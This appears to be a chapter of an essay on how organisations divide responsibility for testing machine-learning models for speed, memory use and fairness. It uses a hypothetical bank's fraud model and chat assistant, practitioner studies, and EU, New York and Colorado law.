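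Qualities that depend on scale tend to surface at the same stage. The practitioners typically built their first models on a small sample stored in a local file. One of them noted that with the full data, even averaging a single column can take a very long time. Others described rewriting slow database queries, feeding data to the model in smaller batches, and adapting code to run without a GPU, all after somebody had chosen the model.

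It is often sensible to delay testing, because many prototypes never become products. Shome and colleagues point out that early engineering work is useful only if the team knows that a prototype will be deployed, and in what form. If the bank's data scientists ran full load tests on 20 models and released one, 19 of those tests would be wasted. Delay becomes a problem when the chosen model turns out to be unusable, as when the fraud model needed 8.5 gigabytes on servers that allowed five.

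A quick early check avoids most of that effort. One practitioner's team trained only shallow decision trees so that its models would not be slow. The bank's data scientists could similarly drop any model whose weights alone exceed five gigabytes. They can do this only if somebody has told them the limit, so a missing requirement still does harm, though it is not the only reason tests happen late.

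Poor communication can also leave problems undetected after deployment. One interviewee described a development team that kept some decisions from the operations staff to save time on coordination. A change to a database query then produced wrong data without stopping the system, and could have caused damage of "close to millions of euros". The company added automatic alerts only after this incident.

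### Why fairness tests may never happen

Postponement explains missing fairness tests less well. At deployment, engineers notice slow models and servers that run out of memory because customers wait and programs crash, but they may not notice unequal errors. A wrongly refused payment looks the same in the server's records as any other refusal, whichever group the customer belongs to.

The interviews about notebooks fit this account. Shome and colleagues asked open questions about quality and identified 20 qualities in the answers, including reliability, portability and cost, but not fairness. The study had only 13 participants and focused on engineering, so it is weak evidence that such teams never consider fairness. But there is no sign in the interviews that they routinely consider it at deployment, as they do scale.

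Difficulty is a better explanation here than it is for latency. Respondents to Lewis and colleagues' survey placed societal and ethical risk among the five hardest attributes to test. They also rated several other attributes in the responsible AI category, which includes fairness, as difficult. This category had the most mixed ratings for importance, and more respondents called its attributes unimportant to test than those of any other category. Lewis and colleagues suggest that testing them may not seem worth the effort. People may also play down the importance of whatever they find hard to test, and a one-time survey cannot separate these explanations.

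A lack of know-how could be part of the difficulty. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 22 practitioners, reports a wide gap between academic ideas of fairness and what companies do, and a shortage of tools that suit industry. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (Mim, Zohra and colleagues, 2025) reports that many practitioners do not know fairness tools exist. The tools that developers still maintain work only with Python and R.

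Lack of data is a more serious obstacle to fairness testing than lack of tools. Once a team has chosen a measure and knows who belongs to which group, comparing rates of wrongful refusal takes two divisions, and Google's list described the basic method in 2017. According to a review by Boufaied and colleagues, a 2019 study by Holstein and others combined interviews with a survey of 267 practitioners. It found that researchers concentrated on algorithms for removing bias, while practitioners were more concerned with collecting data and with checking for bias when they had little information about people's groups.

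Weak incentives explain why some qualities go untested even when testing them is not difficult. Reuel and colleagues compare bias with the environmental impact of models, which developers can estimate from their own records. The average score for reporting environmental impact fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025, though nothing suggests that it had become harder to measure. One interviewee said that the environment had become a "touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad.

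The interviewees described similar pressures around bias. One said that companies played it down because of the political climate. Another said that corporate customers care about toxic output because they worry about their reputation, and that bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to that worry. Developers reported on sensitive content, such as hate speech, more consistently than on any other topic. This is also partly because sensitive content is easier to define and measure, according to one interviewee.

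Boufaied and colleagues cite several studies, including Rakova and others (2021), in which companies put business goals first and teams treated fairness as optional or worked on it only when time allowed.

American lenders, like other companies, often lack data on groups and must choose among conflicting measures of fairness. Yet the covered lenders that Black and colleagues studied all had fair-lending teams, because the law forbids discrimination in credit. These teams' tests were far from perfect, and lenders differ from other companies in more than this law. But missing data and difficulty cannot be enough to prevent fairness tests, since lenders face both and still run them.

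People may also skip a test because they believe somebody else runs it. Lewis and colleagues suggest that model developers may assume others deal with fairness while collecting and preparing the data, though the survey did not ask about this. There is more direct evidence in Nahar and Lewis's study, where five participants considered their job finished once they had delivered a model evaluated for accuracy.

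The same belief could leave the bank's assistant untested. Reuel and colleagues write that organisations choosing a model commonly rely on the developer's published results instead of running their own evaluations. One of their interviewees called bias "very contextual" and said there were no evaluations for it. If the bank's supplier takes that view, it will leave the testing to the bank, the bank will rely on the supplier's report, and nobody will check whether the assistant answers as well in Polish as in English.

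## Who is responsible for the tests

If the assistant's answers in Polish are poor, the bank and its supplier may each think the other should have checked them. Both could have a point, because "responsible for testing" covers several duties that different people can hold: stating the requirement, running the test, paying for it, deciding what happens if the model fails, and answering to the people it harms.

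### Five duties at the bank

At the imaginary bank, the duties might fall like this:

| Duty | Fraud model | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State the requirement | Head of payments for speed and memory, head of compliance for fairness | The assistant's product team |
| Run the test | Data scientists for the model, payments team for the whole approval | Supplier for the model, product team for the chat window |
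| Pay for the test | The bank | The supplier and the bank, each for its own tests |
| Decide on a failure | Head of payments or head of compliance | The bank can delay the launch, but only the supplier can retrain the model |
| Answer for harm | The bank, to its customers | The bank, to its customers, and the supplier, to the bank |

Organisations easily forget to pay for the tests. A load test needs machines like the production servers, and a fairness test needs staff to find out which refused payments were legitimate. Data scientists whose budget and working hours cover only building models will probably skip both tests, even if their job descriptions include testing. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI practitioners in companies, universities and open-source projects. One said he did not have "time allocated" in his normal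 week to think about responsible AI.

Running a test is also different from deciding what to do about the result. The day before the space shuttle Challenger took off in 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol warned that its rubber sealing rings could break in freezing temperatures. According to *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, a superior told the deputy head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". He gave in, the launch went ahead, and a ring broke. The engineers knew about the danger but did not make the final decision. The bank's data scientists would be in the same position if they reported that the fraud model was twice as likely to refuse recent immigrants' honest payments, but the decision was up to a manager who had promised to release the model that week.

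When something has already gone wrong, "responsible" has further meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in separating four. A person can be a cause of an event, have a role with certain tasks or duties, be legally liable, or be morally responsible. An actor is a cause if they are a necessary part of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce the event.

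The operations staff helped cause the fraud model's extra refusals by rounding it to 4 bits after its fairness test. Whoever failed to tell the data scientists about the memory limit also helped cause them. But nobody was assigned to repeat the fairness test. An investigator who looked only for causes would find several people to blame and might miss this unfilled role.

### The model team's argument

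Nahar and Lewis explain the missing tests by missing requirements. Set out in full, the model teams' reasoning would be:

1. Nobody gave the team a requirement beyond accuracy.
2. A team answers only for the requirements that somebody gave it.
3. Therefore, testing latency, memory use and fairness is not the team's job.

Often nobody gave the team such a requirement, although interviewee P14a had all three and still did not feel responsible. But a team can also ask what the requirements are. Nahar and Lewis cite eight participants whose model teams had to understand the whole product to work out what the model needed, which sometimes meant going past the product team to the clients. The bank's data scientists know that a shopper is waiting at the till, so they know there must be a time limit, though they may not know it is 60 milliseconds. They could not guess the fairness limit in the same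 way, because somebody chose the ratio of 1.5, but they could ask whether anyone had chosen a limit.

The claim that a team is responsible only for the requirements it received is more contentious. Most of the developers in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) held something like this view, and thought responsibility meant delivering what their company, its stakeholders or the regulations expected. Some also felt that good quality was their professional duty.

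Professional duty is one reason to reject the claim. Queensborough Community College's *Computers, Information Technology, the Internet, Ethics, Society and Human Values*, a set of course notes, describes negligence as failing to meet the standard of one's profession or position, with harm as a result. The standard applies even if the client never mentioned it, so an electrician who leaves a live wire exposed cannot excuse this by saying the customer never asked for insulation. The comparison is weaker for data scientists, whose profession has few settled rules about what to test. Google's 2017 list of tests is good advice, but no rule requires data scientists to read it.

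The model team also has access that nobody else has. For *Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, Busquim, Araújo and colleagues (2024) held group discussions with five data scientists and two software engineers. One data scientist said that engineers would probably deploy an overfitted model (one that fits its training data too closely to work well on new data) if someone asked them to, because only a data scientist would notice. The model team can also fix a problem most easily, while it can still choose a different model. This argument is strongest for memory and latency, and weaker for fairness at firms that hide which groups customers belong to from the people who build models.

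Data scientists can also foresee some of the harm. Those at the bank know that wrongly refusing a payment can leave a customer unable to pay for her shopping. Porter and colleagues argue that people have a moral duty not to harm others without justification, and this duty does not depend on what the payments team writes down. Data scientists who work further from the customer can foresee less. Widder and Nafus spoke to a researcher whose method could optimise almost any model. When they asked him about worrying uses, he could think only of the general ways people abuse machine learning.

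Many developers feel responsible for more than others require of them. *The Origin and Opportunities of Developers' Perceived Code Accountability* reports interviews with 26 contributors to open-source AI software, who felt responsible for their code although no outside authority held them accountable. A stronger sense of accountability was associated with better code but also discouraged people from contributing. Holding model teams responsible for every quality anybody might care about could similarly discourage contributions.

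The best argument for the claim is that the model team lacks essential knowledge. Only the payments team knows how many payments arrive per second, what else runs on the servers, and how many honest payments the bank's fixed rules already refuse. *Using AntiPatterns to avoid MLOps Mistakes* (Muralidhar, Muthiah and colleagues, 2021) catalogues errors in financial applications and was written partly by staff of the Bank of New York Mellon. It attributes some of the errors to technical faults and others to not knowing enough about how people use the results.

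Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the person's abilities and support, and free of conflict with their other duties. If data scientists were told only to "make sure the fraud check is fast enough and fair", their role would fail at least two of these criteria, because the instruction is unclear and they cannot carry it out without the payments team's figures. The role may also conflict with their other duties if their manager judges them by gains in accuracy.

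The claim is therefore right that the data scientists cannot be held responsible for meeting a limit that nobody set, but it is wrong about measurement. They can still time the model on a stated machine, record its peak memory, ask whether there are limits, and report which tests they did not run. If they told the payments team that nobody had compared refusals between groups, that team would not assume the comparison had been done.

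### When every team makes the same argument

The model team's argument shows at most that the tests are not its own job, and other teams can argue the same way. Nahar and Lewis cite five participants in organisations where the product team also had no plan for testing the whole system and tested it ad hoc, if at all. They also cite five participants, including two of the same people, whose organisations gave the job to an existing quality-assurance group that had no process for testing machine-learning products and no experience of testing them.

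Philosophers call this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computing in the 1990s and listed it with three other barriers to accountability: people treat bugs as unavoidable, they blame the computer, and software owners claim rights to it without accepting liability. Ethics Unwrapped's *therac 25* uses her list to explain the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. The machine had software errors, a failed switch and fewer safety features than earlier versions. When many people help make a machine, each can easily believe that their own small part did not decide the outcome.

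The bank's staff could use the other excuses too. "All models make mistakes" is true but does not explain why one group suffers more of them. "The system refused your payment" leaves out the people who set the threshold.

A person's responsibility for a task does not shrink because others share it. Suppose a data scientist, an operations engineer and the head of compliance could each have asked for a repeat of the fairness test, but none did. The failure of the other two does not excuse any of them, unless they had good reason to believe that somebody else was doing it, as people do when roles are unclear.

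*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which few standards and poor records make it hard to find where a failure began. Better records would help the bank's investigators, but they would not have prevented the unequal refusals, because nobody had the job of testing the model after the operations staff changed it to 4 bits.

Widder and Nafus found that their interviewees readily acknowledged possible harms but almost always thought somebody else should deal with them. They connect this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Modularity lets hundreds of people build something that none of them fully understands, and few engineers would give it up. But it also encourages engineers to treat a harm that involves several parts as outside their own part. One interviewee,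 who had built machine translation demonstrations from other people's components, did not take full responsibility for those components. He expected whoever deployed the service to know about any bias and deal with it.

Some firms gave the leftover work to people with little influence, such as contractors, who are hardly in a position to stop a release. Interviewees described contractors who filled in ethics assessments and wrote model cards, which are short documents about a model's intended uses, tests and limits. One contractor was frustrated at having to finish such tasks for a team he had joined only temporarily.

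### How teams divide the deployment work

How an organisation divides deployment work affects which tests its model team can run. In Nahar and Lewis's study, the model team only handed over its code or model files at four organisations. At two of these, participants reported having to rewrite the data scientists' code. A rewritten model may differ from the one the data scientists tested, so somebody has to check it again.

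A team that deploys its own model, as in 18 of the organisations, can time real requests, so it is reasonable to hold it to a latency limit at deployment. However, it may lack some of the skills that testing requires. Five of these 18 teams were mostly data scientists with little engineering experience, seven were mostly software engineers who had picked up some data science, and only six had a good mix of both. A team of mostly data scientists may not know how to run a load test, and a team of mostly software engineers may not notice that a group is too small for a fairness test.

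In five organisations, one team did everything, so no requirement could get lost in a handover. But the people who built the model also evaluated it, and three of these teams had no software engineers.

Nahar and Lewis cite nine participants, each from a different organisation, who did not feel responsible for testing latency, memory use or fairness. Two came from the four organisations that handed over code, four from the 18 where the model team deployed the model, and three from the five with a single team. These numbers are too small to rank the arrangements, but they provide no evidence that merging the teams is enough to solve the problem.

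Mailach and Siegmund (2023), in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software*, reached a similar conclusion from 73 videos (66 hours) of talks and conversations that an online community of practitioners recorded between April 2020 and May 2022. Most of the speakers were managers or technical leaders, whereas Nahar and Lewis mostly interviewed people who build the systems. Speakers reported slow releases, quarrels between data scientists and engineers, and data scientists tied up in production work, whether the model team or an engineering team put the model into service. One speaker described spending weeks on meetings and emails to help another person load his model, and having to start again with each new version.

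The speakers recommended mixed teams, pairs of data scientists and engineers, and model registries, which store each model with its code, data and measurements. Mailach and Siegmund think tools such as registries treat symptoms, since the causes are often organisational. They also found that some data scientists had no measure of success that mattered to the product, so they could not tell whether a promising prototype was good enough. The study probably overstates how common these problems are, because the researchers picked the first videos by searching for the word "team" and then kept those that discussed such problems.

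Busquim and colleagues' group discussions show that a gap between data scientists and engineers can persist even when they get on well. All seven participants at least partly disagreed that the two groups need to work together on evaluating a model. One engineer had "no idea how our ML model was evaluated", and a data scientist recalled that engineers lost interest when he presented the measures he had used.

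In the discussions, the data scientists gave examples of why evaluation needs both professions. One imagined a client who asks for a certain accuracy and latency. The data scientist would know how to reach the accuracy but might need an engineer to say whether the latency is possible on the available machines. When the researchers asked whether teams should define clear responsibilities for evaluating the model, six participants agreed. The seventh, the engineer who did not know how his team's model had been evaluated, partly disagreed, saying that in his experience everyone already knew what others expected of them.

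### What each group can see

The bank could give the running of tests to any of five groups, and each would miss something.

| Group | Can see | Cannot easily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model team | Training data, every version of the model, its errors on stored payments | The real load, the fixed rules, other software on the servers |
| Product team | The whole approval, the promise to shops, customers' complaints | Why the model makes its errors |
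| Operations staff | Live traffic, crashes, the version that is running | Which refusals were wrong, and which groups they affected |
| Quality-assurance group | The finished product and the written requirements | Requirements that nobody wrote down, and often how models fail |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the bank shows them | Changes after the audit |

Nahar and Lewis suggest that the product team should probably be responsible for testing the whole system, with help from the other teams. This is the most convincing choice for product tests, since a shopper waits for the whole payment approval, not just the model's score. But if a payments team receives an untested model late in the project and it fails, the team can only reject it, whereas earlier tests by the data scientists would have wasted less work.

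The operations staff are the only group that sees every real payment, but only after the model is released. They also need telemetry, meaning automatic measurements from the running product. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any, and the model team could not always look at it. The staff closest to a failure may be blamed for other people's decisions. An article on AIhub cites Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It adds that people in this position also prevent many failures by quietly correcting the system, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. If the operations staff restart the fraud model every Saturday before it runs out of memory, the head of payments may conclude that it has no memory problem.

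A separate quality-assurance group has the advantage that it didn't build the model. *What's my role?* (2024) cites a proposal by Thompson to create additional oversight bodies and give conflicting responsibilities to different people. A payments manager who must both meet a release date and judge whether the model is fit for release has such a conflict. But independent testers can still lack expertise, as the five organisations with inexperienced testers found. The bank's group would have to learn about queues, confidence intervals and slices before its approval meant much.

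Outside auditors are under less pressure to meet the release date, though they may hope the bank will hire them again. Their opinion may also persuade customers who would not believe the bank's own tests. But an audit covers one version of the model at one time. If the operations staff quantised the model a week later, the report would describe a model the bank no longer used.

At the bank, it would therefore be best for each team to run the fraud-model tests for which it has the information. The data scientists would measure memory, speed and refusals by group, the payments team would time complete approvals, and the operations staff would report any change to the model before releasing it. The quality-assurance team could repeat a sample of these tests. Someone still has to check that no test has been missed, which is why many evaluation recommendations call for a named owner.

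### When the model comes from a supplier

Responsibility for testing the assistant is harder to assign, because no group at either company can see everything. The supplier does not know the bank's help pages, instructions or customers, and the bank cannot inspect the training data or control the servers. *No One to Blame* (2026), which classifies the conditions that prevent accountability for AI, distinguishes responsibility diluted among the teams of one organisation from gaps in responsibility between organisations. The bank's chief executive could settle an argument between two of its teams, but nobody is in charge of both the bank and its supplier.

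*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a company may not know about risks in AI it has bought. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not know that they have created a risk. The risk may also come from combining parts and appear only when the buyer puts the system to use. All three could apply to the assistant. The supplier might have quantised the model without telling anyone, never tested Polish, or tested it with good results that no longer hold when the model has to answer from English help pages.

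Van der Maden and colleagues describe a difficulty with testing from outside, which they call the results-actionability gap. The practitioners they interviewed could often collect evidence that a product was failing but could not tell whether the fault lay in the instructions, the search for relevant documents, or the model. If the assistant gets 85% of Polish questions right and 94% of English ones, the bank knows that the assistant does worse in Polish but does not yet know which part is responsible.

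If a bank's model gives poor answers in Polish, the bank's staff can narrow down the cause without access to the training data, though they need a budget for the tests. If they paste the correct help page into the question and the answers improve, the search for help pages was probably at fault. If they translate the page into Polish and the answers improve again, the model was having difficulty working between two languages. If the answers are still poor, the staff can try another supplier's model with the same instructions.

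*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to how much each company contributed to a risk, what it knew and controlled, and what it could have prevented, while the company that uses the AI remains primarily responsible. Under this rule, the supplier would bear most of the responsibility if replies slowed down because it overloaded its servers, and the bank would bear most of it if they slowed down because its staff added 20 pages of instructions to every question. The two would share responsibility for the gap between Polish and English, since the supplier could have tested Polish in general and the bank could have tested it on its own questions.

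It is reasonable for the bank to answer first for a model it cannot see into, because the bank decides whether customers use the assistant at all. By the criteria of Porter and colleagues, "guarantee that the model is fair" would be an unreasonable role for the bank because it could not carry it out. The bank can, however, carry out "do not launch in Polish until the answers have passed a test" without the supplier's help.

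The supplier could make the model team's argument and point out that the bank gave it no requirements. With thousands of customers, it cannot learn each one's needs. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes the resulting pattern, in which companies take responsibility only for the parts they control directly and may ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. But a developer can reduce some harm without knowing every use. One team that Widder and Nafus studied removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection, which finds faces, into face recognition, which identifies people. Customers could still train a face recognition model themselves, but it took more work.

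Widder and Nafus suggest stronger connections between companies, through contracts and through customers routinely questioning their suppliers, as buyers of physical goods already do. The bank could ask which languages the supplier tested, whether it would announce changes in precision, and what p99 latency it would promise at busy hours. Whether it gets answers depends partly on its bargaining power. According to a review on Jotwell, Cobbe and others found that such supply chains increasingly depend on a few very large providers. A medium-sized bank may have to accept the same terms as everyone else.

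Bargaining power may not be enough either. One manufacturer in Nahar and Lewis's study hired four data scientists from another company to build a quality-control model. The manufacturer clearly had more bargaining power and worked with them on the requirements, yet one participant from this project is among the nine who did not feel responsible for such tests. The bank would do better to list each test in the contract and name the company that will run it. If the supplier refuses a test, the bank will then know before the launch that it must run the test itself or buy a different model.

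## What the law requires, and of whom

The bank and its supplier can divide the tests between them by contract, and a team inside the bank can say that nobody asked it for a test. A legislature can override both the contract and the excuse by assigning a test to a particular company. Few laws do this, and those that do mostly concern fairness.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A company that uses a system in its work is a deployer, so a bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both provider and deployer.

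The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text on risk management, requires the provider to test a high-risk system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The model team's argument therefore fails, at least for the company as a whole, because a provider has broken the law if nobody set a threshold. The Act doesn't specify the thresholds, so a provider could limit the ratio of wrongful refusals to 1.5 or to 3, but it would have to defend its choice as appropriate.

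The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. The data must also represent the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. These duties apply to the datasets, not the model's decisions, but Article 9 covers part of this gap by requiring providers to look for risks to fundamental rights.

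Providers must also write technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act lists its contents, including the metrics, any potentially discriminatory impacts, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed. A signed report on the 16-bit fraud model would at least have shown the head of compliance which version she was approving.

For most high-risk uses, including credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside auditor. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and reporting problems. Public bodies, and companies that use credit scoring, must also assess the system's effects on people's fundamental rights before first use.

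The Act regulates companies, so it does not specify whether the data scientists or the payments team should run a given test. It comes closest in Article 17, which requires providers to set out their test procedures and the responsibilities of management and staff. Banks can meet most of that article's requirements through the internal governance rules they already follow.

### Systems that fall outside the Act's testing duties

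Neither of the imaginary bank's two systems would be high-risk. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines a system whose main purpose is detecting fraud is not high-risk, even if it otherwise would be. The Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, also excludes customer support around credit applications, including a tool that explains the form to applicants and tells them how an answer may affect their chances. An assistant that did this badly in Polish could cause an applicant to be refused a loan, even though it played no part in the credit decision.

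The boundary is a little odd. On the same page, software that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits is high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment that someone depends on. A refused card can also leave a customer without food for the evening, though the effects usually don't last as long as those of a delayed or stopped benefit payment.

The bank would still be subject to anti-discrimination law. An EU directive of 2000 forbids suppliers of goods and services to put people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage through an apparently neutral practice, unless they can justify it. A customer's date of arrival in the country is not a protected characteristic, but it is closely related to ethnic origin. So the bank is not obliged to test its fraud model for fairness, but it could lose a lawsuit over a disadvantage that testing would have revealed.

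### When the duties apply, and who takes them over

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and late arrangements for national supervision. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank that released a credit model in November 2027 and did not significantly redesign it could therefore avoid the testing duties for years.

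A company that changes somebody else's system can inherit the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens if the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. If the bank started using its assistant to judge loan applications, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier would then have to hand over documentation, disclose known weaknesses and give the bank access for testing. The supplier can avoid these obligations by stating clearly beforehand that customers must not put the system to high-risk uses, and a supplier with thousands of customers has good reason to include that in its terms.

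Quantisation is harder to classify. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act. Suppose the bank bought a credit-scoring model and rounded its weights to 4 bits, and the gap between groups widened. That looks like a substantial modification, but the bank could not know until it repeated the fairness test. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, notes that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on this question in June.

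The 2026 amendment also makes fairness tests easier to run. The Act had allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to find and correct bias. This permission now also covers deployers and other AI systems, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The bank could use it to check whether its fraud model treats customers differently by ethnic origin, but the amendment does not require it to do so.

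### New York's bias audits

New York City takes the opposite approach, requiring an outside auditor and a prescribed formula. Under Local Law 144, an employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The city has enforced the law since July 2023. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for, or have a financial stake in, the employer or the vendor. A vendor can arrange one audit for several customers, but the employer is still legally responsible for meeting the requirement.

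The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

The city requires this calculation by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 600 candidates from two ethnic groups, X and Y:

| Candidates | Number | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
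| Men, group X | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Women, group X | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.83 |
| Men, group Y | 100 | 30 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women, group Y | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.50 |

The tool selects 26.7% of men and 21.7% of women, a ratio of 0.81. It selects 25% of ethnic group X and 22.5% of ethnic group Y, a ratio of 0.90. Both ratios are above 0.8, the level below which US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a difference as evidence of discrimination. But the tool selects women in group Y at half the rate of men in that group, which is visible only when sex and ethnic group are considered together.

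Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio. An employer that published a ratio of 0.50 would have complied, but would also have given evidence to anyone who wanted to sue under other laws.

Many tools score candidates but don't select them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all candidates. This calculation can miss disparities in whom the employer selects. If half of each group scores above the median, the ratio between the groups' shares is 1.00, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% and all of them are men.

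Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has no such tool, believes its tool is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

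In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on enforcement by New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### Colorado's retreat

In the United States, Colorado came closest to imposing a general duty to prevent unfair results. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments. The legislature postponed the law and then replaced it with SB 26-189. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced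 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It keeps duties of transparency, disclosure and record-keeping but drops the duty of care and the annual assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) describes the change as a sign that opposition from industry and the Trump administration can sway at least some states. Under this law, a Colorado lender will have to tell people about its model but won't have to test whether the model is fair.

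### Whether the vendor answers for its tool

US anti-discrimination law mostly addresses whoever makes the decision, such as an employer or a landlord. Software vendors have argued that they only supply a tool. The leading test of that argument is Derek Mobley's 2023 suit against Workday, whose software many employers use to handle job applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled.

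In 2024 the federal judge allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting candidates to its software. That reasoning matters beyond hiring, because it puts a vendor whose product rejects applicants in a weaker position than one whose product stores applications. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the judge has again refused to dismiss discrimination claims. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights law does not apply, a claim the judge called "odd", according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated.

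Tenants sued SafeRent, whose scores landlords used to screen applicants, alleging that the scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic people who paid with housing vouchers. In a 2024 settlement, SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million and to stop scoring voucher holders in the disputed way, without admitting fault. The settlement sets no precedent, but it gives other vendors an idea of what an untested model could cost them.

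Both suits rely at least partly on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group without good reason. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them.

### Laws about being late

No comparable body of law protects a customer from a slow model. If the bank's assistant takes a minute to answer, the customer can complain or change banks, and the bank can claim against its supplier only if their contract guaranteed a speed. The law deals even less with memory use, since outsiders notice it only through the price. The closest the AI Act comes is to require providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions what computing hardware the system needs.

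Under the 2026 amendment to the Act, an AI system counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health or safety, but not if it serves only purposes such as convenience, "service efficiency" or performance optimisation and has no bearing on safety.

Where lateness can injure someone, regulators do set times. US rules give a new car's rear-view camera two seconds to show its image once the driver starts to reverse. UN Regulation No. 157, on cars that keep their lane and distance automatically, is closer to machine learning, because such cars must recognise other vehicles. If a slower car cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision exceeds:

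relative speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

Time is measured from when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, and the rule applies only if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that. At a relative speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, of which braking at 6 m/s² takes 0.83 seconds. The remaining 0.35 seconds must cover anything the car has not done by then, including deciding to brake and building up brake pressure.

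The regulation sets no latency limit for the recognition model, so the manufacturer has to derive one, much as the bank did by subtracting 90 milliseconds from 150. If the brakes need 0.2 seconds to respond, the software has 0.15 seconds left, plus any time it gained by detecting the other car early. A model that recognised every vehicle but took half a second longer could fail the approval test.

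Instant payments are another exception, besides safety. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer instant transfers that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. A bank that screens these transfers for fraud has to run its model within that limit, which it cannot renegotiate. The rule does not cover card payments.

### Whether mandatory audits become formalities

New York's experience supports the critics who expect companies to treat an audit as paperwork. The employer or vendor pays the auditor, the law fixes the formula but defines no failing result, and employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The AI Act has a similar weakness, since most providers will choose their own metrics and thresholds and then confirm that they met them.

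The Comptroller's review suggests a partial reply. Its auditors found 17 potential violations among companies where the city had found one, so weak enforcement was a large part of the problem. American lenders, with their fair-lending teams, are better evidence that law can change what companies do. They seem to have changed because they could be held responsible for the results. That is a reason to pair any required audit with liability, and to doubt Colorado's new law, which keeps the paperwork but drops the duty of care.

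The law does not settle on one measure of fairness, and the common measures conflict when base rates differ. New York chose selection rates, so its audits don't measure whether the rejected candidates were qualified. The AI Act leaves the choice to the provider, so a data scientist could reasonably complain that it sets no fairness standard for her to meet.

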